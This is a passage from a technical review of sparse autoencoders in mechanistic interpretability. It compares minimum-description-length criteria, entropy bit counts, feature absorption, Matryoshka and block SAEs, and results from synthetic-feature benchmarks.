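The first term grows with the amount of text, while the second is fixed. For example, a decoder with 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. That adds 154 bits per token for a text of a million tokens, but only 0.15 for a billion. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume the text is long enough to ignore the decoder.

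The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose, among adequate models, the one with the shortest total description. It turns Occam's razor into a calculation. Researchers applied it to similar models long before the current interest in SAEs. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel used it to derive a training objective for autoencoders that counts the bits for both the code and the reconstruction error. In 2012, Ignacio Ramirez and Guillermo Sapiro used it to select models in sparse coding.

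For SAEs, "does the job" means keeping the loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{MDL}_\varepsilon(\mathbf{x}) = \min_{\text{SAE}}\ \text{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}) < \varepsilon.$$

An SAE that reaches this minimum is called $\varepsilon$-MDL-optimal, or an MDL-SAE. The loss can be either the reconstruction error or the language model's prediction error when the reconstructions replace its activations. It must stay within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the shortest code would be an empty one.

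### Why a short code need not be readable

A very short code can let a receiver recover a language model's activations exactly without revealing anything about what they are made of. For example, the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, are fully determined by its input text, so a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 needs only the text. Sending the text takes at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits per token, where 50,257 is the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 is the decoder, and because its size is fixed, it adds a negligible number of bits per token when the text is long.

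Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out codes like this with a second requirement, independent additivity. An explanation *e* has this property if the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e(\mathbf{f}) \approx \sum_i e(f_i).$$

The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. Phrases are summed by concatenation, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe one object. Activations are summed by vector addition, so a linear decoder satisfies the condition automatically, because latent *i* adds $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction regardless of the other latents' values. This also makes interventions predictable, because changing one latent changes the reconstruction by a known vector.

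A nonlinear decoder might allow a shorter code, but the effect of one latent could then depend on all the others. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody could check them all.

However, a linear decoder does not guarantee that each direction corresponds to one concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study how much efficiency an SAE loses if every latent must represent a single concept. They measure how far a dictionary mixes concepts by comparing each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the closest true concept direction $\mathbf{v}_\ell$:

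$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big).$$

*P* is zero when every latent matches one concept. In a small example, Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with three latents, two of them active at a time, on data with four concepts that each occurred 20% of the time. The latents' directions started out close to single concepts, but training turned them into mixtures because mixtures reconstructed the data better. They also prove that when the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, any SAE whose latents each match one concept needs more active latents to reach an error at least as low.

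The proof assumes perpendicular concepts that are either fully present or absent, and latents that each represent a whole concept or a sum of concepts. It also assumes the objective is to minimize L0 rather than bits. Minimizing bits changes when the objective favors merging two concepts that often occur together, but it doesn't rule merging out, so an MDL-SAE can satisfy independent additivity and still have latents that are hard to interpret.

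### Counting the bits

Independent additivity also determines how to count. If an analyst is to read each latent separately, its cost should be separate too, and the description length of the code is the sum of the costs of the individual latents. The lowest possible average cost of sending a latent's value is its entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_{\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha,$$

where $p^i_\alpha$ is the share of tokens on which latent *i* takes the rounded value $\alpha$. A latent that is only ever on or off costs 0.08 bits per token if it is on for 1% of tokens, 0.47 bits at 10% and a full bit at 50%. A latent with many possible strengths costs more, since the receiver also needs its value whenever it fires. Correlations between latents earn no discount, because a code that used them would send several latents jointly. The exception that Ayonrinde and colleagues allow is a hierarchy in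 which a child latent can fire only when its parent does.

For a rough estimate that ignores how often each latent fires, they use an upper bound:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

In a dictionary of *D* latents, each active latent needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it and *B* bits to encode its strength.

The bound shows how counting bits differs from counting active latents. In an SAE with 65 active latents per token (its L0), a dictionary of 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, identifying one latent takes 14.6 bits, so each active latent takes 21.6 bits in total. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, which raises the total per token from 1,405 to 1,470 bits if L0 stays the same. The larger dictionary gives a shorter code only if L0 falls to 62 or below. Under L0 alone, any reduction at the same error would count as an improvement.

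The penalty on dictionary width is fairly weak, however, because it grows only with the logarithm of *D*. The bound is also loose. It treats the active latents as an ordered list, and sending them as an unordered set saves about 300 of the 1,405 bits. Using differences in how often latents fire would save more.

### The GPT-2 comparison

The numbers in that example come from an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared it with two extremes. One sends the 768 raw numbers of each activation. The other is a one-hot code, whose dictionary has a separate entry for every possible activation, so exactly one latent is active. They assume one entry for each possible 128-token sequence, which gives $50{,}257^{128}$ entries.

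| Code | Values sent | Bits to identify each | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 14.6 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One-hot | 1 | 1,999 | 2,006 (published as 13,993) |

The published one-hot figure does not follow from the bound, which gives $7 + 128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 2{,}006$ bits when $L_0 = 1$. A reader asked about the discrepancy under the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*. According to the reply, the second term, 1,999, had been multiplied by 7, the number of bits in a value. But each index needs to be sent only once. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest code, as the reply noted, but the one-hot code is now shorter than the raw activations instead of much longer.

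The one-hot figure also depends on counting every possible sequence. A dictionary with one entry for each activation in an actual text of a billion tokens would need only 30 bits to identify an entry. But its decoder would contain one vector per token, and sending it at 7 bits per number would take 5,376 bits per token, the same as sending the raw activations. The decoder can be left out of the count only if the dictionary is small compared with the data.

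The comparison with raw activations also favours the SAE because the SAE reconstructs 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing apart from rounding, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition requires every candidate to meet the same tolerance. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code can send a number with a loss of 7% of its variance in at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits on average. All 768 numbers would then take at most about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's 1,405. A practical code would need somewhat more, and tighter counting would lower the SAE's figure. The SAE may still be the shorter code, but probably by much less than the factor of almost four in the table.

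### Choosing among trained SAEs

To find an MDL-SAE in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a five-step procedure:

1. Set the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels that all meet it.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, which gives the precision the values need.
4. Calculate each latent's entropy from a histogram of its rounded values, and add up the entropies.
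5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

All latents share one level of precision. A reader of the forum version suggested setting it separately for each latent, since some may only signal that something is present while others may carry a fine-grained value. The reply was that the entropy already reflects much of this difference, because a latent that takes only two values has an entropy of at most one bit, however finely the others are rounded.

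Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on the images, usually for more than 1,000 passes over the data, and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding the active latents to about 5 bits each changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the SAEs' errors already differed.

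Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long descriptions because many values had to be sent, and the length rose in proportion to L0. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits or, in the densest codes, like the diffuse patterns found by principal component analysis. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also had long descriptions, because identifying the active latents took many bits. Their latents resembled whole digits, close to copies of particular images. Dictionaries between these extremes had the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

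Strokes are an appealing result because they break a digit into reusable parts. The minimum also has a precedent in *Features as the simplest factorization* (Bricken et al., 2023), which reported "bounces" in entropy on synthetic data at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features. MNIST has no known true features, so the claim that strokes are the right answer rests on how a sample of latents looks. The MNIST experiment also used pixels instead of a network's activations. It shows that description length can have a minimum between the extremes on real data, but not that this minimum gives the most interpretable latents in a language model.

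This result depends on using test images. A dictionary of memorised training images could reconstruct the training set with one active latent per image, and identifying each entry would take few bits. But it would not reconstruct new images within the tolerance unless it had an entry close to every digit anyone might write. The widest SAEs needed early stopping because they had begun to overfit.

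### A tolerance based on what the activations are for

The selected dictionary depends on $\varepsilon$, but the procedure doesn't specify how to choose it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) base this tolerance on how much error a task can withstand. They gradually degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and measured how well simple classifiers and predictors worked on them. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the loss was no more than about 10%. They used these two levels as the tolerances.

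Fel and colleagues wanted to compare SAEs with a design in which latents come in blocks. A block of *b* latents switches on as a unit and can represent any point in a *b*-dimensional region, such as the different orientations of a curve. With *G* blocks, of which *k* are active, their description length for one activation is

$$L_\delta(\mathbf{x}) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\mathbf{z}) + L_\delta(\mathbf{r}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\mathbf{D}).$$

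The terms are the bits needed to specify the active blocks, the values inside them ($\mathbf{z}$), the part of the activation that the blocks fail to reconstruct ($\mathbf{r}$), and the dictionary ($\mathbf{D}$), whose bits are spread over *N* tokens. The third term lets us compare models with different errors, because a less accurate model needs more bits for $\mathbf{r}$ to bring the total error down to the tolerance $\delta$.

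Blocks make the first term much smaller. If 16 of 8,192 blocks are active and each contains three latents, specifying them takes about 164 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same 48 active latents out of 24,576 would need about 497, because any combination of latents can be active. But a larger block has more values to send. Fel and colleagues trained 288 models with different block sizes, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions, and models with blocks needed fewer bits than SAEs with single latents at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tested. Even 16-dimensional blocks used only about three dimensions on average.

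Reconstruction error fell whenever the dictionary, the number of active blocks or the block size grew, so it could not have been used to choose the block size. The result also affects independent additivity, because the latents within a block have no separate meaning. The contributions of different blocks still add up, but an analyst has to interpret each block as a whole. The shortest code therefore came from relaxing the assumption that every concept is a single direction.

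### Training on bits

Neither of these studies used description length as a training objective. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this a limitation because training many SAEs to select one takes a lot of compute. A more basic problem is that selection can only choose among the dictionaries that ordinary training produces, so if every candidate has absorbed features, the selected one has them too.

They leave training on entropy to future work. The main obstacle is that entropy is computed from a histogram of rounded values, so, like L0, it gives no useful gradient. They suggest getting around this with either a straight-through estimator, which uses an artificial gradient for the rounding step, or a Bayesian prior on the latents.

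Ordinary SAEs already do something similar if description length is defined loosely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, uses the L1 norm of the code as its description length. But rescaling the latent values changes their L1 norm without changing the number of bits needed to send them with the same relative precision.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, come closer to training on bits. They reduce every latent to one bit, on or off, and add an entropy penalty to the reconstruction loss:

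$$-\alpha_e\sum_i \bar{p}_i \log_2 \bar{p}_i,$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the share of a batch on which latent *i* is on. A second penalty discourages latents from varying together, so that the sum of their separate entropies is closer to the entropy of the whole code. For the step from a real number to a bit, they use the gradient of a smooth curve as a substitute. The entropy penalty is not quite a full bit count, because it leaves out the corresponding term for the latent being off.

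They trained these autoencoders on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one layer of Llama 3.2-3B. To score each latent's interpretability, they had a language model describe the common features of the tokens that most distinctively activated it, then judge whether held-out tokens fitted the description. In four of the five layers, the binary autoencoder had more active latents than any alternative, and more latents with a score above zero. However, its average score was lower than a TopK SAE's in all five. In layer 11 of the smaller model, it had 5,464 active latents with an average score of 0.36, compared with 3,417 and 0.44 for TopK.

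Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard to put into words, and report that the binary autoencoder has the best average once some low-scoring latents are removed. This is weak support, since removing low scores raises any average. They also expect the autoencoder to split a feature that varies continuously, such as a colour, among several latents, because each latent holds only one bit. When they combined four bits into each latent, the reconstruction loss in layer 11 fell by 40% and the number of active latents fell by almost half. The experiments show that an entropy penalty is workable on language models of this size, but they do not test the MDL criterion itself, because Cho and colleagues did not compare the total description lengths of autoencoders matched for error.

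Another approach is to use a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to each latent to limit how much information it can carry, and penalises the information that gets through. The noise is meant to blur the distinction between nearly identical latents and so favour more general ones. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this approach on a one-layer language model, with 256 of 2,048 latents active. An ordinary TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activations. The variational version explained at most 33%, and turning off the information penalty raised this only to 35%.

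Almost all the damage came from adding the noise before selecting the latents. The median difference between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, and the noise was at least 80 times larger. When Baker and Li passed the same token through the same SAE twice, the two sets of active latents overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. JumpReLU also failed, because the noise changed how many latents were active. The public implementations they examined avoid the problem by fixing the noise level and never adding noise, but their penalty is then the sum of squared latent values, which no longer limits information. Baker and Li's results are evidence against adding noise before a hard selection step, but they don't show whether a bit count would work as a training objective if the selection were stable.

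## What counting bits says about split and hierarchical features

Training an SAE on a bit count is difficult, but for small cases one can calculate it by hand. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this for two toy models, one with two features that sometimes occur together and one with a general feature and a specific one. In both models, every candidate code reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the codes differ only in L0 and bit count.

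All the features are yes/no, so the average number of bits needed to encode a latent on each token is its entropy. The standard code in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an outcome with probability *p*. A latent that is active on 10% of tokens therefore takes 3.32 bits when it fires and 0.15 bits when it doesn't, which averages to $H(0.10) = 0.469$ bits per token.

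L0 counts only the latents that fire, but a silent latent still adds a little to the bit count on every token, so the two measures can disagree.

### A third latent for "both"

Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, with both firing when both features are present. Or it can add a third latent for the sum of the two directions, which fires in place of the other two when both features are present. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the second arrangement feature splitting, although a latent for "A and B" is closer to what Bussmann and colleagues call composition.

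If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, so the third latent fires on 1% and the other two fire on 9% each. If A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, the third latent fires on 8% and the other two fire on 2% each.

| A and B together | Latents | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
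| 8% | three | 0.12 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, because the third latent saves one firing every time the features coincide. The other two latents then fire less often and need fewer bits, but the total description is shorter only if this saving exceeds the bits the third latent adds. With independent features, the third latent adds 0.081 bits and saves only 0.065. When the features coincide 8% of the time, it adds 0.402 bits and saves 0.655.

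For these frequencies the break-even point is at about 2.5% of tokens, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. There is a simple approximation for rare features. Moving a small share *q* of tokens from the two original latents to a third saves about $q\log_2(1/p_A) + q\log_2(1/p_B)$ bits and costs about $q\log_2(e/q)$, where *e* ≈ 2.718. The third latent therefore shortens the code when

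$$p_{AB} > e\, p_A\, p_B,$$

that is, when the features occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. This is a low bar. Two features that are each present on 1% of tokens pass it if they coincide on 0.027%. In real text, features that belong to the same topic probably pass it often, so a bit count would prevent combined latents mainly for features that are close to independent, such as colour and shape.

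The three-latent code also may not be the better description at 8%. One of its latents means "A without B" and another means "B without A", so an analyst can't always tell from either one alone whether A is present. If the language model uses A and B separately, two plain latents would be easier to work with. The bit count doesn't reflect this because it depends only on frequencies.

Mencattini and colleagues reach a different condition for merging, because they measure cost by L0 and study dictionaries with too few latents. In one of their examples, two latents have to cover three concepts and both may be active at once. Replacing a latent for concept *j* with a merged latent for *i* and *j* lowers the reconstruction error exactly when

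$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i).$$

For two features that are each active on 10% of tokens, merging is better if they coincide on more than 5% of tokens. They stress that this depends on how often the features occur together, not on their correlation, and they construct one case where merging is better at zero correlation and another where it is worse despite a strong correlation. Description length in bits does depend on how the joint rate compares with $p_A p_B$, the rate at which independent features would coincide. The two approaches can therefore lead to different dictionaries for the same data.

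### Animals and birds

The other toy model has a hierarchy. Suppose "animal" is present on 20% of tokens and "bird" on 5%, and every bird is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that a conventional SAE would learn two latents that never fire together, one for "bird" and one for "other animal". This is full absorption, because the "bird" latent also writes the "animal" direction. The two latents cost

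$$H(0.05) + H(0.15) = 0.286 + 0.610 = 0.896 \text{ bits.}$$

The alternative is to keep a latent for "animal" that fires on birds too, and to send the value of "bird" only when "animal" is on. A quarter of animals are birds, so this costs

$$H(0.20) + 0.20 \times H(0.25) = 0.722 + 0.162 = 0.884 \text{ bits.}$$

The hierarchical code is shorter for any choice of frequencies, as long as some animals are birds and some are not. Two facts about entropy explain why. By the chain rule, the fewest bits that can convey two facts together, called their joint entropy, equal the cost of the first plus the cost of the second once the first is known:

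$$H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B \mid A).$$

When "animal" is off, "bird" must also be off and takes no bits to encode, so the hierarchical code reaches this minimum exactly. The exclusive pair conveys the same three possibilities (no animal, other animal, bird), so it has the same joint entropy of 0.884 bits. But its two latents are encoded separately, and by subadditivity the sum of their separate entropies is at least the joint entropy, with equality only if they are independent. Latents that never fire together are not independent, because one firing rules out the other, so encoding them separately takes 0.012 bits more than the minimum.

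L0 ranks the codes the other way round. The exclusive pair has one active latent per animal, or 0.20 per token. The hierarchical code has two active latents on birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues print its L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.45 here, but the second term should be weighted by how often an animal is present:

$$L_0 = p_A + p_A\, p_{B|A} = p_A + p_B = 0.25.$$

The slip doesn't affect their bit counts, which include the weight, or their conclusion that minimising L0 never favours the hierarchy.

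### What this means for a parent that keeps firing

A Matryoshka SAE is meant to learn the latents of the hierarchical code, with "animal" firing on all animals and "bird" also firing on birds. But its loss doesn't link the two latents, and the standard bit count, which sums the entropy of each latent separately, gives a third result.

| Latents | How the code sends them | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
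| "other animal" and "bird" | separately | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| "animal" and "bird" | "bird" only if "animal" is on | 0.25 | 0.884 |
| "animal" and "bird" | separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |

With separate coding, the dictionary that keeps the parent intact needs the most bits of the three. It uses 0.124 bits more than the minimum, ten times the absorbed dictionary's excess, because "bird" firing makes "animal" certain but the code still uses bits for both. The first and last rows swap order only if the parent is present on more than half of all tokens.

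The running example of "starts with E" (10% of tokens) and "elephant" (1%) gives the same result. Two intact latents take 0.550 bits when sent separately. If the general latent does not fire on elephants, they need only 0.517. Counting bits therefore rewards absorption, though a little less than L0 does, with a saving of 6% instead of 9%. If the code sends "elephant" only when "starts with E" is on, the intact pair takes 0.516 bits, about 0.001 less than with absorption.

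All dictionaries that convey the same facts without loss have the same joint entropy, so the sum of separate entropies is smallest for the dictionary whose latents are closest to independent. In the first toy model, two independent features already take the minimum of 0.938 bits, so adding a third latent can't reduce the total. When the two features coincide on 8% of tokens, the minimum is 0.680 bits, and the three-latent code comes close to it. A parent and its child are strongly dependent by definition, so an MDL-SAE chosen by separate entropies will tend to have absorbed parents. Keeping the parent intact gives a lower bit count only if the code uses the hierarchy.

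Ayonrinde and colleagues do this in their exception for hierarchies, where they count each child's entropy given that the parent is on. A Matryoshka SAE doesn't guarantee that a child fires only with its parent, as some later SAEs do, but an analyst could still choose a likely parent for each latent after training and count bits conditionally. The chain rule holds for any two latents, so this works even if the child sometimes fires without its parent. Listing one parent for each of 65,536 latents would take 16 bits per latent, or about a million bits in total, which is negligible over a billion tokens.

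The MDL criterion sets one error tolerance, whereas the Matryoshka loss rewards good reconstruction at several dictionary sizes. This is similar to sending descriptions to several receivers, some of which need only a rough one. Suppose one receiver needs to know only whether an animal is present, and another also needs to know whether it is a bird. With the exclusive pair, "animal" can be worked out only from both latents, so each receiver needs the full 0.896 bits, for a total of 1.792. With an intact parent, the first receiver needs 0.722 bits and the second needs 1.008, for a total of 1.730. The intact parent now gives the shorter total, even though its latents are coded separately and the code makes no use of the hierarchy. A criterion with a single tolerance leaves out this benefit, which the Matryoshka prefixes are meant to provide.

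### How far the examples extend

The hierarchical code has only a small advantage in the animal example, and a modest change to the set-up can remove it. Adding "fish" on another 5% of tokens splits animals into birds (5%), fish (5%) and others (10%). Three exclusive latents then take 1.042 bits. A code that sends "animal" and then, if it is on, a separate yes or no for "bird" and for "fish" takes slightly more, 1.046 bits, because it doesn't use the fact that no bird is a fish. Sending the kind of animal as one choice among three takes 1.022 bits. So gating each child by its parent is not always enough, and with many mutually exclusive children the code also has to represent them as alternatives. If the children are independent of each other once the parent is present, gating alone reaches the minimum.

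Real latents also have activation strengths, which the yes/no examples leave out. Keeping "animal" active on birds means sending 0.05 more values per token. At 7 bits per value, the precision Ayonrinde and colleagues assume for GPT-2, the extra values add 0.35 bits per token, nearly thirty times what the hierarchical code saved. Any precision above about a quarter of a bit per value would cancel the saving.

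This comparison is fair only if one number is enough for both features on birds. If "animal" and "bird" vary in strength independently, a merged latent can't reconstruct both, and the two codes no longer have the same error. If the strength of "animal" can be predicted from that of "bird", a better code could send it in almost no bits. The first toy model has the same problem. With independent features, the third latent saves 0.01 values per token, which outweighs its 0.016 extra bits if each value takes more than 1.6 bits. But it can match the two-latent code's reconstruction only if A and B always have the same relative strength.

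The examples also ignore the bits needed to describe the decoder. This doesn't affect the animal example, because both codes have two latents. In the first toy model, the third latent needs its own direction, which takes 6,144 bits at GPT-2's width of 768 numbers and 8 bits per number. The latent saves 0.253 bits per token, so it makes up for those extra bits after about 24,000 tokens.

More seriously, training doesn't hold the error fixed, as the toy models do. Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which the SAE can trade error for sparsity. Each child direction is a shared parent direction plus a child-specific part of length $\alpha$, and the child-specific parts are perpendicular to the parent and to each other. When *k* children are active, *k* child latents reconstruct the activation exactly, at a penalty of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but loses the child-specific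 parts, which leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone gives the lower loss when

$$\alpha^2 \le \lambda\,\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

With two children active, the specific parts disappear if their squared length is below $\lambda/2$. L0 then has the opposite effect from the elephant example, because it keeps the general latent and drops the specific ones. The MDL criterion would allow this only if the lost detail fits within the tolerance, so the outcome depends on $\varepsilon$ instead of $\lambda$.

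### Is description length a fairer yardstick?

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In the post that presented the first Matryoshka SAE, Nabeshima pointed out that this plot is biased against any method that prevents absorption, because absorption lowers L0 at the same error. Nabeshima called description length a promising step towards a better measure but left open which metric is right.

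The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) gives some support to the complaint. Its Matryoshka SAEs do worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the plot of error against L0, but they score best on several other tests, including absorption. It finds more generally that the plot does not reliably indicate how well an SAE will do on downstream tasks.

Whether bits would be fairer depends on how one counts them. The upper bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ wouldn't help. Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAEs, trained on a small language model, often reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size at the same L0. With an L0 of 30 and 7 bits per value, the bound gives 648 bits per token for a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and 609 for an ordinary SAE with 10,000. The Matryoshka SAE looks worse by this count than by L0 because its extra width adds bits.

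Taking into account how often each latent fires would narrow the gap somewhat. In the 36,864-latent Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, about 22 of the 32 active latents are among the first 2,304. Identifying 32 latents in the whole dictionary takes about 485 bits. Using a code that first records whether each one is in that early group reduces the total to about 425. But latents in ordinary SAEs also fire at very uneven rates, so a similar code would save bits there too, and it isn't clear which kind of SAE would save more.

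Nobody appears to have published a measured bit count for a Matryoshka SAE, though Ayonrinde et al. and Fel et al. counted bits for other designs. A useful measurement would compare a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE at the same error and count the bits needed to encode the latent values. It would report two totals, one with each latent coded separately and one with each latent coded given its likely parent. The toy examples suggest that the Matryoshka SAE would do poorly on the first total, but they don't settle the second, which depends on how predictable the strengths of parents and children are in a real language model.

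## Tests on data whose true features are known

Calculations with invented frequencies show which dictionary scores best under an objective, but not whether training finds it. Checking this on a language model is hard because nobody has a list of the features the model uses. Researchers can train a probe to detect the first letter of a word, but they have no comparable reference for most latents, so they also train SAEs on synthetic data. They choose the feature directions and which features occur in each sample, then add up the directions of those present. After training, they can compare every latent with the true features.

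One way synthetic data is easier than real activations is that every sample is a sum of fixed directions by construction, whereas for language models this is only a hypothesis. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore describes its benchmark as a lower-bound test. A design that fails even when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing does not guarantee that it will.

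### A small tree of features

Bussmann and colleagues used synthetic data to observe absorption directly. They arranged features in a tree and gave each one its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. The root of the tree is always present and doesn't count as a feature. Each feature can occur only when its parent is present, and then does so with a fixed probability specific to that parent and child. Samples contain 1.23 features on average.

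They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data for 40,000 steps, with 200 samples per step. Both had 20 latents, one for each feature. The Matryoshka SAE used Nabeshima's random prefixes and an L1 penalty, which the training procedure adjusted to keep the average number of active latents near 1.23, the true average number of active features.

In the ordinary SAE, the parent latents did not fire when a child feature was present, and the child latents' decoder directions pointed partly along the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents fired whether or not a child feature was present. Each decoder direction closely matched one true feature, although the parents' directions still contained a little of their children's.

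The tree experiment shows that the Matryoshka loss can prevent absorption, but the conditions were favorable. The SAE was given the correct number of latents and the correct target sparsity, neither of which is known for a language model. The 20 feature directions also fit into 20 dimensions without overlapping, so the SAE did not have to deal with superposition.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Nabeshima found that the Matryoshka SAE learned the true features on most runs but not all. In the failed runs, a few latents, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state. Even when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in every batch, one of two runs missed a feature.

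### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted synthetic data that would be large and messy enough to separate good designs from bad ones. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

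They generate each sample in four steps:

1. They draw one random number per feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch on every feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features very common and most of them rare, with base frequencies from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
2. They apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and the trees extend three levels below their roots. A child switches off if its parent is off, and if several siblings are on, only one of them, chosen at random, stays on.
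3. They draw a strength for each remaining feature, with an average between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
4. They multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add a constant vector.

Each sample has about 34 active features on average. The first two steps would make children rarer than intended, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the children's initial probabilities.

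The third step encourages absorption. Before scaling, a feature's strength typically varies by little more than a tenth of its average, so the ratio of a child's strength to its parent's is nearly constant. A single latent that writes both directions can therefore reconstruct the pair almost perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five designs on 200 million samples each: L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, which subtracts each selected latent's contribution before choosing the next. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. The Matryoshka SAEs used BatchTopK and had prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. They did not test ordinary TopK SAEs or dictionaries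 selected by description length.

### Better latents, worse reconstruction

To measure how well the learned directions match the true ones, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features so that no feature belongs to two pairs and the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity of the pairs. With *m* latents, *N* features, decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and true directions $\mathbf{v}_\ell$, all of length one, it is

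$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)} \sum_{(i,\ell)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_\ell|.$$

MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, although it averages cosine similarities. A score of 1 means every latent points exactly along a different feature.

A latent can have the right direction and still fire at the wrong times, so the tests also measure how well each latent detects the feature closest to it. The reported score is the average of all the latents' F1 scores.

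Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for both direction and detection, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on both measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions to make the directions overlap more, matching pursuit reconstructed even better and matched the true features even less. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between and were nearly equal. On this data, reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the features.

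An F1 of 0.88 is well below what logistic regression probes achieved. Trained with the correct labels, they averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes are linear, so the information was available to a linear encoder. Features that are not single directions can't explain the gap here, though people often attribute the weaknesses of SAEs on language models to them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, how often features occur, how much their strengths vary and how deep the trees are. The Matryoshka SAEs generally still had the highest-quality latents, except when feature strengths varied a lot. In that case plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

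However, all the variants kept the trees, and two-thirds of the features in the standard data belong to a tree. The benchmark therefore shows that the Matryoshka loss helps when much of the data is hierarchical, as it was designed to, but not how much of the advantage would remain without a hierarchy.

### Latents that almost never fire

The Matryoshka SAEs did noticeably worse at the lowest L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to dead latents, defined here as latents that never fire in a test of a million samples. BatchTopK SAEs also had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, but the increase was larger for Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents did fire very occasionally, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

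Part of the problem is the auxiliary term from Gao and colleagues, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the full dictionary misses. This is the wrong target for a dead latent among the first 128 of a Matryoshka SAE, because those 128 latents are also trained to reconstruct the sample without the rest, and they miss far more than the full dictionary does.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each prefix its own auxiliary term:

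$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m\,\|\mathbf{r}_m - \hat{\mathbf{r}}_m\|_2^2.$$

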